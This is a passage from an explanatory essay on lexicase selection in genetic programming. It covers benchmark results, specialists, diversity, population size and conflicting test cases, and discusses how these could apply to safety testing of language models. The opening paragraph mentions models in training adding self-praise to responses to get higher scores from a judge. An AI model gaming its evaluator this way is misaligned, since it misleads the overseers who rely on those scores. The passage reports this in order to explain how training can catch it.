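Looking for missing criteria during training reduces the need to foresee them. *Online Rubrics Elicitation from Pairwise Comparisons* (Rezaei, Vacareanu and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to compare responses from the model in training with those from an earlier version and turn the differences into new criteria. This can catch habits that appear only during training, such as adding self-praise about a response's relevance to get a higher score from the judge. Training with the added criteria improved results by up to 8% over a fixed rubric. However, the new criteria enter the same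 weighted sum as the old ones, so good scores on other criteria can still offset a failure on a new one.

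## Evolved programs that must pass every test

Most of the evidence on lexicase selection comes from genetic programming, a branch of evolutionary computation that evolves computer programs. The search starts with random programs, often about a thousand, and runs each one on a set of test cases. Each case pairs an input with the correct output, and a program's error on a case is how far its output is from the correct one. The programs selected as parents then produce new programs by mutation, which changes random pieces of a program, or crossover, which splices two programs together. Most of the experiments below used PushGP, a system that evolves programs in a language called Push. A Push instruction that lacks the inputs it needs does nothing instead of causing a crash, so randomly altered programs still run.

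### The calculator problem

*Assessment of Problem Modality by Differential Performance of Lexicase Selection* (Spector, 2012) introduced lexicase selection for *modal problems*, which require a program to do qualitatively different things in different circumstances. One example was a geometry calculator that has to return a perimeter, an area or a volume, depending on the formula requested.

Spector's 2013 talk *The calculator problem and the evolutionary synthesis of arbitrary software* described attempts to evolve an ordinary pocket calculator. Each test pairs a sequence of key presses with the number the display should show and whether the error flag should be on. Some tests only enter digits, while others do one operation, chain several, or divide by zero. Evolution failed at first, which Spector blamed partly on averaging, because it gave kinds of tests with many cases too much influence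 on the search.

There are 100 possible pairs of digits but only ten ways to divide a single digit by zero. If the tests include all of these, a program that can only display pairs of digits passes 100 cases, and one that can only handle division by zero passes ten. The first program's average score is ten times as high, although a working calculator needs both pieces of code.

With lexicase selection and several other changes to the system, evolution produced programs that passed some fairly large sets of calculator tests, but they did not generalise to new key sequences.

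### Uncompromising problems

Helmuth, Spector and Matheson (2014), in *Solving Uncompromising Problems with Lexicase Selection*, argued that the method suits a wider class of problems. They call a problem *uncompromising* if good results on some cases can never excuse a result on another case that is worse than it could have been. Let $T$ be the set of test cases, $P$ the set of all programs the search could produce, and $p(t)$ the error of program $p$ on case $t$. The problem is uncompromising if $p$ counts as a solution exactly when

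$$p(t_i) \le p_j(t_i) \quad \text{for all } t_i \in T \text{ and all } p_j \in P$$

A solution therefore has the lowest achievable error on every case, which is usually zero. Their contrasting example is a wind turbine controller, tested in both low and high wind. If no controller can be the best in both conditions, the designer has to accept a compromise, and an average is one way to choose it.

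In an uncompromising problem, trade-offs between cases exist only during the search, so a program that is perfect on some cases and terrible on others may be a more useful parent than one that is mediocre on all. The solution will need what the first program does perfectly.

### Experiments on four problems

Helmuth and colleagues tested this on four problems, one of them in two versions:

- *Finite algebras*: build a formula from a single operation on the numbers 0, 1 and 2. Given $x$, $y$ and $z$, it must return $x$ if $x$ and $y$ differ and $z$ if they are equal. The researchers used two different operations, A1 and A2.
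- *Digital multiplier*: design a circuit that multiplies two three-bit numbers. The error is the number of wrong output bits.
- *Factorial*: compute the factorials of the numbers from 1 to 10.
- *Word count*: count the characters, words and newlines in a file of up to 100 characters. The 242 test files included 22 edge cases, such as very short files. A successful program also had to be right on 550 files that the search had not used.

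The comparison methods were tournament selection and implicit fitness sharing, which runs tournaments on scores that give more weight to rarely solved cases. The researchers tried several tournament sizes, with separate runs for each. The table shows results for the best size for each method, which slightly favours the comparison methods. All methods had the same population size and generation limit.

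| Problem | Cases | Population | Runs | Lexicase successes | Best tournament | Best fitness sharing |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Algebra A1 | 27 | 1,000 | 100 | 99 | 7 | 73 |
| Algebra A2 | 27 | 1,000 | 100 | 100 | 26 | 88 |
| Multiplier | 64 | 5,000 | 100 | 100 | 0 | not run |
| Factorial | 10 | 1,000 | 100 | 51 | 0 | 0 |
| Word count | 242 | 1,000 | 200 | 11 | 0 | 0 |

Fisher's exact test, which estimates how often chance alone would produce a difference this large, gave a p-value of 0.001 or less on every problem. The word-count result is still modest, since lexicase selection failed in almost 95% of runs. The multiplier result also depended on the size of the search, since an earlier attempt that used lexicase selection but a smaller population and fewer generations found no perfect three-bit multiplier.

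The factorial problem shows that averaging can mislead a search even when every case calls for the same code. The factorial of 10 is 3,628,800, so errors on the largest inputs dominate the total. Three ways of rescaling the errors to between 0 and 1 were tried, but none produced more than one success in any set of tournament runs. With one of them, many runs filled up with programs that returned the input unchanged, which is correct for 1 and 2 and gave a better total than most random programs. Lexicase selection needed no rescaling, but it did worse than tournaments in preliminary tests on problems with real-number errors, a weakness that epsilon-lexicase selection later addressed.

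### Why weights on single cases miss rare combinations

Fitness sharing did far better than plain tournaments on the algebras, so giving rare successes more weight can bring much of the benefit. For pass-or-fail cases, the score of program $i$ is

$$f(i) = \sum_{t \in T_i} \frac{1}{n(t)}$$

where $T_i$ is the set of cases that $i$ passes and $n(t)$ is the number of programs in the population that pass case $t$. If only one program passes a case, it earns a full point for it, and if 500 programs pass, each earns 1/500.

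The formula takes account of how rare each success is, but not of how rare it is to succeed on two particular cases together. Suppose ten programs take four tests, a, b, c and d, and each program passes two of them:

| Cases passed | Number of programs | Fitness-sharing score of each | Lexicase probability of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| a and b | 4 | 0.4 | 6.25% |
| c and d | 4 | 0.4 | 6.25% |
| a and c | 1 | 0.4 | 25% |
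| b and d | 1 | 0.4 | 25% |

Five programs pass each case, so every case is worth 1/5 and all ten programs tie. A tournament on these scores picks each program 10% of the time, including the only one that combines a with c.

Under lexicase selection, that program can win only if a or c comes first. If a comes first, the pool shrinks to the four programs that pass a and b and the one that passes a and c. They all fail d, so the winner depends on whether b or c comes sooner, and the two are equally likely. The same reasoning applies if c comes first. Since a or c comes first in half of all shuffles, and the program wins half of those, it wins 25% of the time. Each combination of passed cases is selected a quarter of the time, however many programs share it.

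Changing the weights on the four cases would not solve the problem. The scores of the two rare combinations add up to the total weight of all four cases, and so do the scores of the two common ones. The rare combinations therefore cannot both score higher than both common ones.

*Co-solvability*, a later extension of fitness sharing, gives credit for pairs of cases instead. In this example it would give each of the two rare programs a score of 1 and each of the others 1/4. But it ignores combinations of three or more cases, and the computation it needs grows with the square of the number of cases.

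The experiments can't show how much of lexicase selection's advantage comes from combinations, because fitness sharing also had a handicap on the word-count problem. The researchers divided all errors on that problem by 100,000, the penalty for giving no answer. A miscount of one or two then hardly changes the score, so a file that most programs get slightly wrong has almost the same weight as one they get right.

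### Results on program synthesis benchmarks

Four problems are too few to support a general claim. Helmuth (2015) assembled 29 exercises from introductory programming courses in *General Program Synthesis from Examples Using Genetic Programming*, a suite now known as PSB1. Helmuth ran PushGP 100 times on each exercise with each selection method, and a run again counted as a success only if it produced a program with a perfect score on unseen tests.

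| Exercise | Lexicase | Tournament | Fitness sharing |
|---|---|---|---|
| String Lengths Backwards | 66 | 7 | 10 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 51 | 8 | 16 |
| Negative to Zero | 45 | 10 | 8 |
| Syllables | 18 | 1 | 7 |
| X-Word Lines | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Vector Average | 16 | 14 | 13 |
| Median | 45 | 7 | 43 |
| Smallest | 81 | 75 | 98 |
| All 29 exercises (of 2,900 runs) | 576 | 252 | 345 |

Lexicase selection solved 22 of the exercises at least once, while tournament selection and fitness sharing each solved 13. Lexicase selection did significantly better than both other methods on eight exercises, fitness sharing did so on one (Smallest), and tournament selection did so on none. Choosing parents at random solved two exercises, so a few are easy enough that solving them is little evidence of a good selection method.

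Programs that passed every training test often failed on unseen tests. On an exercise called Super Anagrams, 14 lexicase runs produced a program that passed all the training tests, and none of the 14 programs generalised. Overfitting also explains part of the loss on Smallest, where at least ten lexicase runs passed the training tests but did not generalise. These two exercises and three others score answers only as right or wrong, and all five were among the ten exercises with the most overfitting. A rubric judge that gives yes-or-no verdicts provides equally coarse information.

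*Benchmarking Parent Selection for Program Synthesis by Genetic Programming* (Helmuth and Abdelhady, 2020) compared 21 selection methods on 12 of the PSB1 exercises, again with 100 runs each. The methods were ranked by number of successes, and the ranks were averaged over ten exercises. Standard lexicase selection had an average rank of 6.2, fitness sharing 15.1 and tournament selection 15.2. Variants of lexicase selection took the first ten places. The best of them, which uses only a sample of the cases in each generation, had an average rank of 2.2. These ranks somewhat exaggerate the gap because more than half of the methods were forms of lexicase selection, so a method that fell just behind all of them would drop many places. Only some of the differences between individual methods were statistically significant.

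PSB2, a second suite from 2021 with exercises such as Fizz Buzz and finding a greatest common divisor, provides less evidence. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* (2024) reports that lexicase selection beat other methods on both suites, but the two comparisons it cites used only PSB1. *Informed Down-Sampled Lexicase Selection* (2023) used exercises from PSB2, but it compared versions of lexicase selection only with one another. The advantage over aggregated selection is therefore best documented on PSB1, in papers that Helmuth, one of the method's developers, wrote or co-wrote.

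Of the 299 publications covered in the 2026 survey by Geiger and colleagues, 106 concern program synthesis and 101 concern symbolic regression, which means finding a formula that fits data. The survey describes strong results in many fields but also cites studies in which the evolved programs generalised poorly. It notes that lexicase selection is still not the default in genetic programming. To encourage adoption, it recommends adding the method to standard software, reducing the number of settings users have to tune, developing the theory further, and comparing the many variants on common benchmarks.

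### How far safety evaluations resemble program tests

The tests in these experiments were exact and took little compute to run, and one program could pass them all. Safety evaluations only partly share these advantages.

Some safety tests can be scored exactly. For example, a log can show whether an AI agent deleted a file it was told to leave alone. Other tests require judgement, such as whether medical advice is dangerously unclear, and in the rubric study the evaluating judge agreed with physicians only about as well as physicians agreed with each other. Language models also usually sample their responses at random, so the same model may pass a test once and then fail it. One wrong verdict among a thousand cases changes an average by a tenth of a percentage point, but under lexicase selection it can eliminate a candidate if that case comes up early.

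The difference in computation is much larger. A word-count run could last 300 generations, with 1,000 programs run on 242 tests in each, or 72.6 million program executions. The medical models in the rubric study wrote about 154,000 responses over a whole training run, and another language model had to judge each one. Evolving a thousand language models in the same way would take far too much computation, so any practical use in alignment needs fewer candidates, fewer tests or something that takes less computation to vary than a whole model.

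Whether one model can pass all the tests depends on which tests the developer includes. A model can both refuse to help with a poison and answer a cooking question, since these are responses to different prompts. But if nine raters prefer one answer and a doctor prefers the other, no reward model can agree with all ten, and the problem is no longer uncompromising. The same is true of a rubric that rewards both completeness and brevity if no response can get the best score on both.

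A developer could treat a short list of unacceptable behaviours as uncompromising and accept trade-offs on everything else. Software developers already do something similar. Helmuth and colleagues note that most large applications ship with known bugs, and that passing every test is strictly required mainly for mission-critical programs.

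## Specialists: candidates poor on average that carry a rare skill

Lexicase selection finds more correct programs than tournament selection on the benchmarks, but those results don't explain why. A run on Replace Space with Newline, a PSB1 exercise, offers one clue. The run ended with 45 correct programs in a single generation, all children of the same parent. That parent ranked in the worst quarter of its generation by total error, and the grandparent ranked close to last. Tournament selection would almost certainly not have chosen either.

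Helmuth, Pantridge and Spector (2019), in *Lexicase Selection of Specialists*, tested whether specialists like these explain the method's success more generally. They extended the work a year later in *On the Importance of Specialists for Lexicase Selection*. Their main experiments used eight PSB1 exercises, with populations of 1,000 programs and tournaments of seven.

### How often each method picks a poorly ranked parent

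The researchers ranked the programs in each generation by total error and recorded the rank of every parent. Lexicase selection took 7.9% of its parents from the worst half of the population, compared with 3.3% for tournament selection. If no two programs tie, the probability that a tournament picks the program ranked $i$ is

$$p(i) = \frac{(P-i+1)^t-(P-i)^t}{P^t}$$

where $P$ is the population size, $t$ the tournament size, and rank 1 the best. Adding this up over the worst half gives $(1/2)^7$, or 0.78%. The observed figure was higher because many programs had the same total error, which made their order in the ranking arbitrary.

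More than nine in ten parents chosen by lexicase selection ranked in the better half of the population by average score. The rest were specialists, because lexicase selection only picks a program that has the best score on at least one case.

Such programs can be selected because only a few cases decide each selection. The exercises had at least 100 training cases each, but a selection rarely used more than 25 and often used fewer than 10. A program could fail all the remaining cases and still be chosen as a parent. Mirror Image was an exception because its programs answer only true or false, so many of them tie on each case and selection needs more cases to separate them.

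Parents chosen by lexicase selection tended to have better totals later in a run. But even near the end of successful runs, lexicase selection chose parents with poor totals far more often than tournament selection did, according to *Specialization and elitism in lexicase and tournament selection* (2018).

### Removing the programs with the worst totals

These counts show that lexicase selection picks specialists, but not that picking them helps the search. To test that, Helmuth and colleagues filtered the population in each generation, keeping only the X% of programs with the lowest total error, and chose parents from those. They varied X from 10 to 100 in steps of 10. At 30%, 300 of the 1,000 programs remained.

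For a given order of cases, the filter can change a lexicase pick only by removing the program that would have won, because that program has the best score among the remaining programs at every step. If poorly ranked winners help the search, lexicase selection should succeed less often as the filter gets stricter. Tournament selection's success should hardly change, because it seldom picks poorly ranked programs.

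In the table, "yes" means the success rate varied significantly with the share of programs kept. For lexicase selection, keeping more programs meant more successes. Diversity here is the share of the population with a distinct list of outputs on the training cases.

| Exercise | Lexicase | Lexicase, mutation only | Tournament | Lexicase diversity under stricter filters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Last Index of Zero | yes | no | no | fell |
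| Mirror Image | yes | no | yes | fell |
| Negative to Zero | yes | yes | yes | fell |
| Replace Space with Newline | yes | yes | no | fell |
| String Lengths Backwards | yes | yes | no | fell |
| Syllables | yes | no | no | fell |
| Vector Average | yes | yes | no | rose, down to 30% kept |
| X-Word Lines | yes | yes | no | fell |

Lexicase selection did worse under stricter filters on all eight exercises. Tournament selection was much less sensitive to filtering. Its success rate changed significantly on just one exercise, Negative to Zero, even when only the best 10% of programs remained. By the formula above, that filter excludes the programs that would normally supply almost half of tournament selection's parents.

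The "mutation only" column repeats the experiment without crossover, which produced most of the children in the original runs. Each child instead had one parent and differed from it only by random insertions and deletions of instructions. This version succeeded in many more runs at every filter setting, but the filter still reduced its success rate on five of the eight exercises. On those five, specialists were useful even though the search could not combine their code with that of other candidates.

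The researchers tested for a trend across all ten settings, so the result does not show how much of the loss comes from removing the worst half. The strictest filter also removes programs with better totals than most of the population, and few people would call all of those programs specialists. The researchers also did not compare the filter with one that blocks an equal number of winners at random. The experiment still shows that lexicase selection benefits from candidates that a ranking by total would reject, which is the most important finding for averaged reward.

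### Averages over a few cases at a time

In a second experiment, the researchers made tournament selection more like lexicase selection. For each pick, they drew a random subset of the cases, about 10% on average, and chose the program with the lowest total error on that subset. They compared this with the other methods on 11 exercises, with 100 runs per exercise, using only mutation to create new programs.

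| Exercise | Tournament | Random subsets | Lexicase |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compare String Lengths | 3 | 45 | 32 |
| Replace Space with Newline | 41 | 88 | 87 |
| String Lengths Backwards | 27 | 62 | 94 |
| X-Word Lines | 0 | 1 | 61 |
| All 11 exercises (of 1,100 runs) | 265 | 542 | 674 |

Random subsets were significantly better than tournaments on eight exercises, and lexicase selection was significantly better than random subsets on four. A method that still adds up errors can therefore get much of the benefit, as long as it adds up only a few at a time and changes which ones.

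The improvement depended on searching the whole population for each pick. Using random subsets of cases within tournaments of seven gave results no better than ordinary tournaments. A specialist can win only if it is in the tournament when the cases it does well on come up, and a given program enters only about 0.7% of tournaments of that size.

### Whether diversity explains the results

Populations are also more varied under lexicase selection than under tournament selection, so perhaps variety helps the search and the specialists are incidental. *Tiebreaks and Diversity* (2018), which studied simulated four-legged robots that had to cross walls of different heights, suggested that lexicase selection may succeed because of greater diversity.

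Diversity alone is usually not enough to find a correct program. *Novelty search* selects candidates whose outputs differ most from those of similar candidates, whether or not the outputs are correct. *Comparing and Combining Lexicase Selection and Novelty Search* (Jundt and Helmuth, 2019) tested it on nine PSB1 exercises, with 100 runs each. It solved Mirror Image 72 times, Last Index of Zero once, and the other seven never. Novelty search produced diverse populations faster than lexicase selection, but lexicase selection solved all nine exercises at least once. A program that has to produce 100 strings or numbers can differ from others in a huge number of ways without being any closer to correct.

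Diversity did help when combined with selection for correct answers. Jundt and Helmuth gave each program a novelty score on every case and shuffled these scores in with the errors. After 1,000 generations, this version was significantly better than plain lexicase selection on five of ten exercises and worse on one. It succeeded 39 times on Compare String Lengths, while plain lexicase selection succeeded 9 times.

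The filter experiment also suggests that diversity is not the whole explanation. On Vector Average, stricter filters made the population more diverse, but success still fell.

Lexicase selection sometimes makes one candidate the parent of a large share of the next generation, which is called *hyperselection*. *The Impact of Hyperselection on Lexicase Selection* (Helmuth, McPhee and Spector, 2016) reports generations in which a single program received over 90% of the picks. On seven of nine exercises, a program received at least 10% of the picks at least about once every 25 generations. Under tournament selection with tournaments of seven, no program ever received as much as 5%. Hyperselection was more common in successful runs, so it might have been the real source of lexicase selection's advantage.

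To find out, they ran lexicase selection 2,000 times in each generation and ranked the programs by how often it picked them. They then chose the actual parents through tournaments of seven based on this ranking. The same programs were still picked most often, but none received as much as 5% of the picks. This method succeeded in 333 of 900 runs, compared with 296 for lexicase selection and 86 for ordinary tournaments. Its results did not differ significantly from those of lexicase selection on any exercise.

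The results evidently depend on which programs the method favours, and hyperselection is not necessary. However, the experiment does not separate the effect of specialists from that of diversity, because diversity stayed about as high as under lexicase selection.

Populations can also regain diversity after losing it. In *Effects of Lexicase and Tournament Selection on Diversity Recovery and Maintenance*, Helmuth, McPhee and Spector (2016) saved 12 populations from runs on two exercises. They continued each population for 20 generations, 100 times with lexicase selection and 100 times with tournament selection, and tracked the share of programs with distinct lists of errors.

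- *High diversity at the start (above 90%).* Lexicase selection kept it high. On Replace Space with Newline, tournaments reduced it to around 50% within ten generations.
- *Low diversity at the start (below 15%).* On the same exercise, lexicase selection raised the median above 50% within eight generations, while tournaments produced almost no increase.
- *After a collapse of at least 25 percentage points.* Lexicase selection regained about 15 to 20 points on Replace Space with Newline. Tournaments lost further diversity in three of the four populations across both exercises.

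Because both methods started from the same populations, these differences must come from selection. They are evidence that lexicase selection causes diversity, but not that diversity causes success. Recovery was also unreliable, and some lexicase runs collapsed again.

### A test problem with many paths

Nobody knows in advance which intermediate programs will lead to the solution of a programming exercise. *An Exploration of Exploration* (Hernandez, Lalejini and Ofria, 2021) therefore uses an artificial problem in which the good starting points are known. A candidate is a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 100. Scoring starts at the highest number and continues to the right until a number is larger than the one before it. Each position in that stretch scores its own number, and every other position scores zero.

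A perfect candidate has 100 in every position, so its stretch has to start at the first one. A later start earns points just as quickly in the beginning but has a lower ceiling. With only five positions, two candidates might look like this:

| Candidate | Scores on the five positions | Total | Ceiling from this start |
|---|---|---|---|
| P | 50, 40, 30, 20, 10 | 150 | 500 |
| Q | 0, 0, 90, 80, 70 | 240 | 300 |

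A method that compares totals picks Q. Lexicase selection treats each position as a test case, so it picks P whenever position 1 or 2 comes first, which is 40% of the time. Q cannot easily move to a better starting position. If its first number rose above 90, scoring would begin there. Unless the second number was also at least 90, scoring would then stop before reaching the 90 in the third position, and Q would lose most of its total.

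The main experiments evolved 500 candidates for 50,000 generations, with 50 repeats and no crossover. Under tournament selection of size eight, each population soon settled on one starting position and got stuck. Lexicase selection kept many starting positions and reached significantly higher totals.

Hernandez and colleagues also found limits to its advantage when they varied the length of the list. The best candidates ended close to perfect with 10, 20 or 50 positions and did fairly well with 100. They did much worse with 200 or more, partly because any one position then comes first less often. Epsilon-lexicase selection improved the results with a margin of 0.1 or 0.3 but made them worse with a margin of 5 or 10. Adding novelty scores also made them worse, so the benefit that Jundt and Helmuth found does not occur on every problem.

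The diagnostic shows most clearly how a candidate with a poor total can be the better one to build on. But it is unusually favourable to case-by-case selection, because each position rewards something no other position does, whereas in most test suites many cases check the same ability.

### From specialist to finished model

In all these experiments, a specialist is useful for the descendants the search can produce from it. A finished program has to pass every test, so it cannot be a specialist. Helmuth and colleagues leave open how the search gets from a specialist to a finished program. Crossover may combine two specialists' code. The mutation-only runs and the diagnostic show that a specialist's descendants can also acquire the missing abilities one change at a time.

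It is also possible that specialists contribute no code at all. Moore and Stanton, in *When Specialists Transition to Generalists*, studied populations of wall-crossing robots over 5,000 generations. Early on, a few robots could cross some of the 100 wall heights, scattered across the range. In the most successful run, nearly the whole population could eventually cross all but the tallest walls. They suggest that the early specialists' genes may have spread, or that the specialists may only have set a standard other robots had to meet, but they did not trace which happened.

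For alignment, it matters whether a skill is only kept in the population or is also present in the released model. In the earlier example with a thousand cases, keeping candidate A is worthwhile mainly because it might lead to C, which passes both A's safety cases and B's ordinary ones. Some specialists may contribute little to such a combination. Lexicase selection would keep a model that refuses every request, because it passes every test that calls for a refusal. But neither that model nor one that always complies has learned to tell harmful requests from harmless ones.

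Standard reward training has no crossover step. The closest counterpart in the recipes Lambert describes is training one final model to imitate several experts. The final model could learn a rare safety skill from one expert this way, but imitation usually minimises an average loss over prompts, so the skill could still be lost. To prevent that, the developer would need to include enough prompts that call for the skill and use answers from the expert that has it. Developers can also merge models by averaging their weights, but a skill found in only one model may not survive the merge.

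Training the specialist further corresponds to mutation. It could add the missing abilities but also erase the skill that made the model worth keeping. Evolutionary search can tolerate such losses because it produces and tests many children. A developer with a handful of language models can make far fewer attempts, and would have to check the rare cases separately after each one.

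## When a rare case is lost: small populations and conflicting cases

Lexicase selection gives a specialist a good chance of becoming a parent, but not a guarantee. Suppose there are $C$ test cases, and one candidate is the only elite on one of them. If that case comes first in the shuffle, which happens with probability $1/C$, the candidate wins at once. Its chance in any single pick is therefore at least $1/C$. A generation usually makes about as many picks as there are candidates, $N$, each with a fresh shuffle, so the probability that all of them miss this candidate is at most

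$$\left(1-\frac{1}{C}\right)^{N} \approx e^{-N/C}$$

With 1,000 candidates and 100 cases, the chance that a given case never comes first in a generation is about 0.00004. With 20 candidates and 1,000 cases, it is 0.98. The first setup is typical of genetic programming, and the second is closer to what is practical for a developer of language models. La Cava and colleagues derived the equivalent formula for the chance that a given case comes first at least once. With 1,000 picks and 1,433 cases, that chance is about 0.5.

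The risk is often lower than this bound, because a candidate can also win when its case comes later. In the earlier example with a thousand cases, only 40 separated candidates A and B, and A led on ten of those. The chance that 20 picks would all miss A was $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. If the developer had included only one of the ten safety cases, A would have led on one of the 31 cases that separated the candidates, and that chance would have been 52%.

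A specialist also has to get through many generations, because its descendants may need a long time to acquire the missing abilities. Shahbandegan and Dolson (2024), in *On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives*, use this formula for the probability that a type of candidate survives $G$ generations:

$$P_{\text{survival}} = \left(1-(1-p)^{N}\right)^{G}$$

Here $p$ is the type's probability of winning one pick, and the formula assumes that the rest of the population stays the same. If $p$ is 1/100 and $G$ is 500, halving the population from 1,000 to 500 lowers the probability of keeping this specialist type from 98% to 4%.

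Down-sampling, which uses only some of the cases in each generation, adds to the risk. If each generation uses a random 10% of the cases, a specialist's one strong case is missing nine times out of ten. When that case is missing, a specialist that is elite on no other case cannot become a parent. Geiger and colleagues note that random down-sampling can leave out an important case for several generations in a row.

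Developers can prevent a permanent loss by storing, outside the population, a copy of the model that does best on each safety case. This takes only storage, but they have to know which cases are worth saving a model for.

### Copies of a case act as weights

If $k$ of the $C$ cases are copies of one another, one of the copies comes first with probability $k/C$. *Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* gives an example. With four cases a, b, c and d, each comes first a quarter of the time. If the test set is a, a, b, b, c, d, a and b each come first a third of the time, and c and d each come first a sixth of the time. The population is now more likely to lose the specialists on c and d, although their scores have not changed.

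This weighting is easy to overlook because lexicase selection has no weights to set. Even cases that differ have this effect if the same candidates do best on all of them. For example, a safety test set might contain 200 paraphrases of a request for bomb-making instructions and one question from a user who hints at suicide. The model that is best at refusing the bomb requests would be about 200 times as likely to be selected as the model that is best at noticing the hint.

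In a sum, a test case with enough copies can outweigh all the others. Under the strict lexicase rule, once one copy has filtered the pool, the other copies change nothing, because every candidate left has the same score on them. Having many copies makes a case likely to come up early, but other cases still come first in some shuffles.

A developer can also deliberately copy a critical case to protect it. Adding 49 copies to a set of 1,000 cases reduces the chance that 20 picks all miss the case's only specialist from 98% to 38%. However, the developer must know which case is critical, and the copies slightly reduce the protection of every other case.

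### An experiment with duplicate cases

*Lexicase Selection Parameter Analysis* also used an artificial problem to measure the effect of duplicates. Each candidate is a list of 100 numbers between 0 and 100. It scores its largest number on the matching test case and zero on the other 99. No candidate can do well on more than one case, so the population needs a separate specialist for each.

The researchers compared populations of 50, 100, 500, 1,000 and 5,000. To the original 100 cases, they added 0, 100, 200 or 400 duplicates of randomly drawn cases. They ran each combination 50 times. Each run had a budget of 1.5 billion evaluations, where one evaluation is one candidate tested on one case, so a larger population or test set left fewer generations. Without duplicates, a population of 50 ran for 300,000 generations and a population of 5,000 ran for 3,000. With 400 duplicates, the population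 of 5,000 ran for 600.

They counted the cases on which at least one candidate scored 99 or more. Without duplicates, the populations of 5,000 achieved this on all 100 cases in every run, and smaller populations did worse. With 100 or 200 duplicates, the largest populations still did best, but results got worse as the number of duplicates rose. With 400, populations of 1,000 did best, followed by those of 500 and then 5,000. The largest populations still had candidates specialising on nearly every case, but they had too few generations to perfect them.

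The survival bound helps explain these results. When 400 duplicates are drawn at random, about two of the original 100 cases get no copy, and each of these comes first in only one in 500 shuffles. In a population of 1,000, the specialist on such a case is not selected in up to 13.5% of generations, so it is unlikely to last through the run's 3,000 generations. In a population of 5,000, it is not selected in at most about 0.005% of generations.

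Larger populations were also slower when specialists were not needed. In a second problem, all 100 numbers counted, and one candidate could score well on every case. Within the budget, only populations of 50, 100 and 500 produced a candidate that scored at least 99 on every case. A developer with a fixed budget therefore has to choose between keeping more specialists and improving candidates for longer.

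### Why too few cases are also a problem

La Cava and colleagues also expect lexicase selection to do badly with very few cases. With two cases and no ties, at most two candidates can become parents, however large the population. Their offspring make up the whole next generation, so diversity collapses. If most candidates pass both cases, selection is nearly random.

The two possible parents are also at opposite extremes, because lexicase selection picks only candidates at the corners of the Pareto-optimal set. Shahbandegan and Dolson illustrate this drawback with the example of choosing a car for quality and low cost. Most buyers want something in between, but lexicase selection would pick only the best car or the cheapest one.

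The same would happen if a developer gave lexicase selection two overall scores, one for helpfulness and one for harmlessness. The most helpful and the most harmless models would become parents, but a model that came a close second on both never would. The method is better suited to many specific tests, because a model with good judgement can be the best on some of them. Even then, Shahbandegan and Dolson consider it clearly the wrong choice for anyone who wants a compromise among all the objectives.

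### When a request for help and a request to refuse conflict

Shahbandegan and Dolson place pairs of objectives on a scale with three broad categories. Two objectives are *aligned* if any improvement on one also improves the other, *orthogonal* if performance on one is unrelated to performance on the other, and *contradictory* if improving one makes the other worse.

Suppose one test prompt asks how much paracetamol is safe for a toddler with a fever, and another asks how to poison a housemate with it. A model should answer the first and refuse the second. A model that always helps passes only the first test, and one that always refuses passes only the second. If the population contains only these two models, each is selected half the time, and the tests seem to conflict even though a model that can tell the prompts apart would pass both. Once such a model appears, it dominates the other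 two and replaces them.

Two tests conflict if no single policy can satisfy both. For example, tests written by poison-control staff and by a safety team might both use the prompt "What dose of paracetamol is fatal?", but the first requires a number and the second requires a refusal. A model that answers half the time would pass each test half the time. If the score is the pass rate, this model comes second on both tests and is never selected as a parent while the population also contains a model that always answers and one that always refuses.

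More context can remove the conflict. If the first test states that the user works at a poison-control centre, the two inputs differ, and one model can pass both. Other conflicts remain, such as when two people disagree about which of two responses is better. Keeping a candidate for each side preserves both options, but someone still has to decide which one to release.

With one test on each side, even a small population almost always keeps both models. The chance that 20 picks all go to the same side is about two in a million. But if 990 cases reward always helping and ten reward always refusing, all 20 picks miss the refusing model 82% of the time. With 1,000 picks, this happens about 0.004% of the time.

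### How large a population conflicting cases require

*On the robustness of lexicase selection to contradictory objectives* studies an extreme version of the problem, with many cases that all conflict. A candidate is a list of $D$ whole numbers $v_1, \dots, v_D$, and its score on case $i$ is

$$O_i = v_i - \sum_{j \ne i} v_j$$

Adding one to any number raises one score by a point and lowers every other score by a point. The search starts with every number at zero. The first candidate to improve on one case is therefore worse than its parent on all the others, and it can win only if its own case comes first. For it to have at least an even chance of surviving $G$ generations, the population must satisfy

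$$1-\left(1-0.5^{1/G}\right)^{1/N} \le \frac{1}{D}$$

The left side is the smallest chance per pick that gives even odds of survival, and the right side is the chance that the candidate's case comes first. Solving for $D$ gives the largest number of conflicting cases that a population can handle:

| Population | Conflicting cases, 500 generations | Conflicting cases, 50,000 generations |
|---|---|---|
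| 20 | 3 | 2 |
| 100 | 15 | 9 |
| 1,000 | 152 | 89 |
| 5,000 | 760 | 447 |

The required population grows roughly in proportion to the number of cases, but only slowly with the number of generations. Running a hundred times as many generations requires a population about 1.7 times as large.

Shahbandegan and Dolson tested the limit mainly in a stochastic model of evolution, which they had checked against real runs in earlier work. They set $G$ to 500 and ran each setting 30 times. When the population was below the limit, strict lexicase selection stayed at the starting point and never found an optimal candidate, and more time would not have helped. Above the limit, success depended only on whether the search had enough time.

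They also compared the theory with an earlier experiment that ran 512 candidates for 50,000 generations on 100 conflicting cases. Lexicase selection ended with optimal candidates for about 40 cases. This is close to the survival formula's prediction, which gives a 50% chance that a single specialist survives when there are about 46 cases, and a 50% chance that every specialist survives when there are about 35. Non-dominated sorting, a standard method that ranks candidates by which others dominate them, kept optimal candidates for about 90 cases. It can therefore be a better choice when cases conflict strongly, although the Pareto-optimal set can grow very large, which is also a problem in prompt search.

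Epsilon-lexicase selection keeps every candidate within a small margin of the best. *Theoretical Limits on the Success of Lexicase Selection Under Contradictory Objectives* (Shahbandegan and Dolson, 2023) found that conflicting cases affect it much more strongly than the strict method. The 2024 paper found that larger fixed margins required larger populations. A margin that adapts to the spread of scores in the population reduced the problem but did not remove it.

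The researchers do not fully explain this weakness. It probably arises partly because a specialist that is the sole best on a case can now lose even when that case comes first. Unless it leads by more than the margin, close rivals stay in the pool and may beat it on a later case. This matters for alignment because judge models and reward models often give continuous scores, for which the strict rule is a poor fit.

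Real test sets are unlikely to contain this much conflict. Shahbandegan and Dolson regard their problem as a worst case, since a hundred objectives will rarely all contradict one another. The population limit still applies to any candidate that survives because of a single case, whether or not that case conflicts with the others.

### What an auditor can calculate

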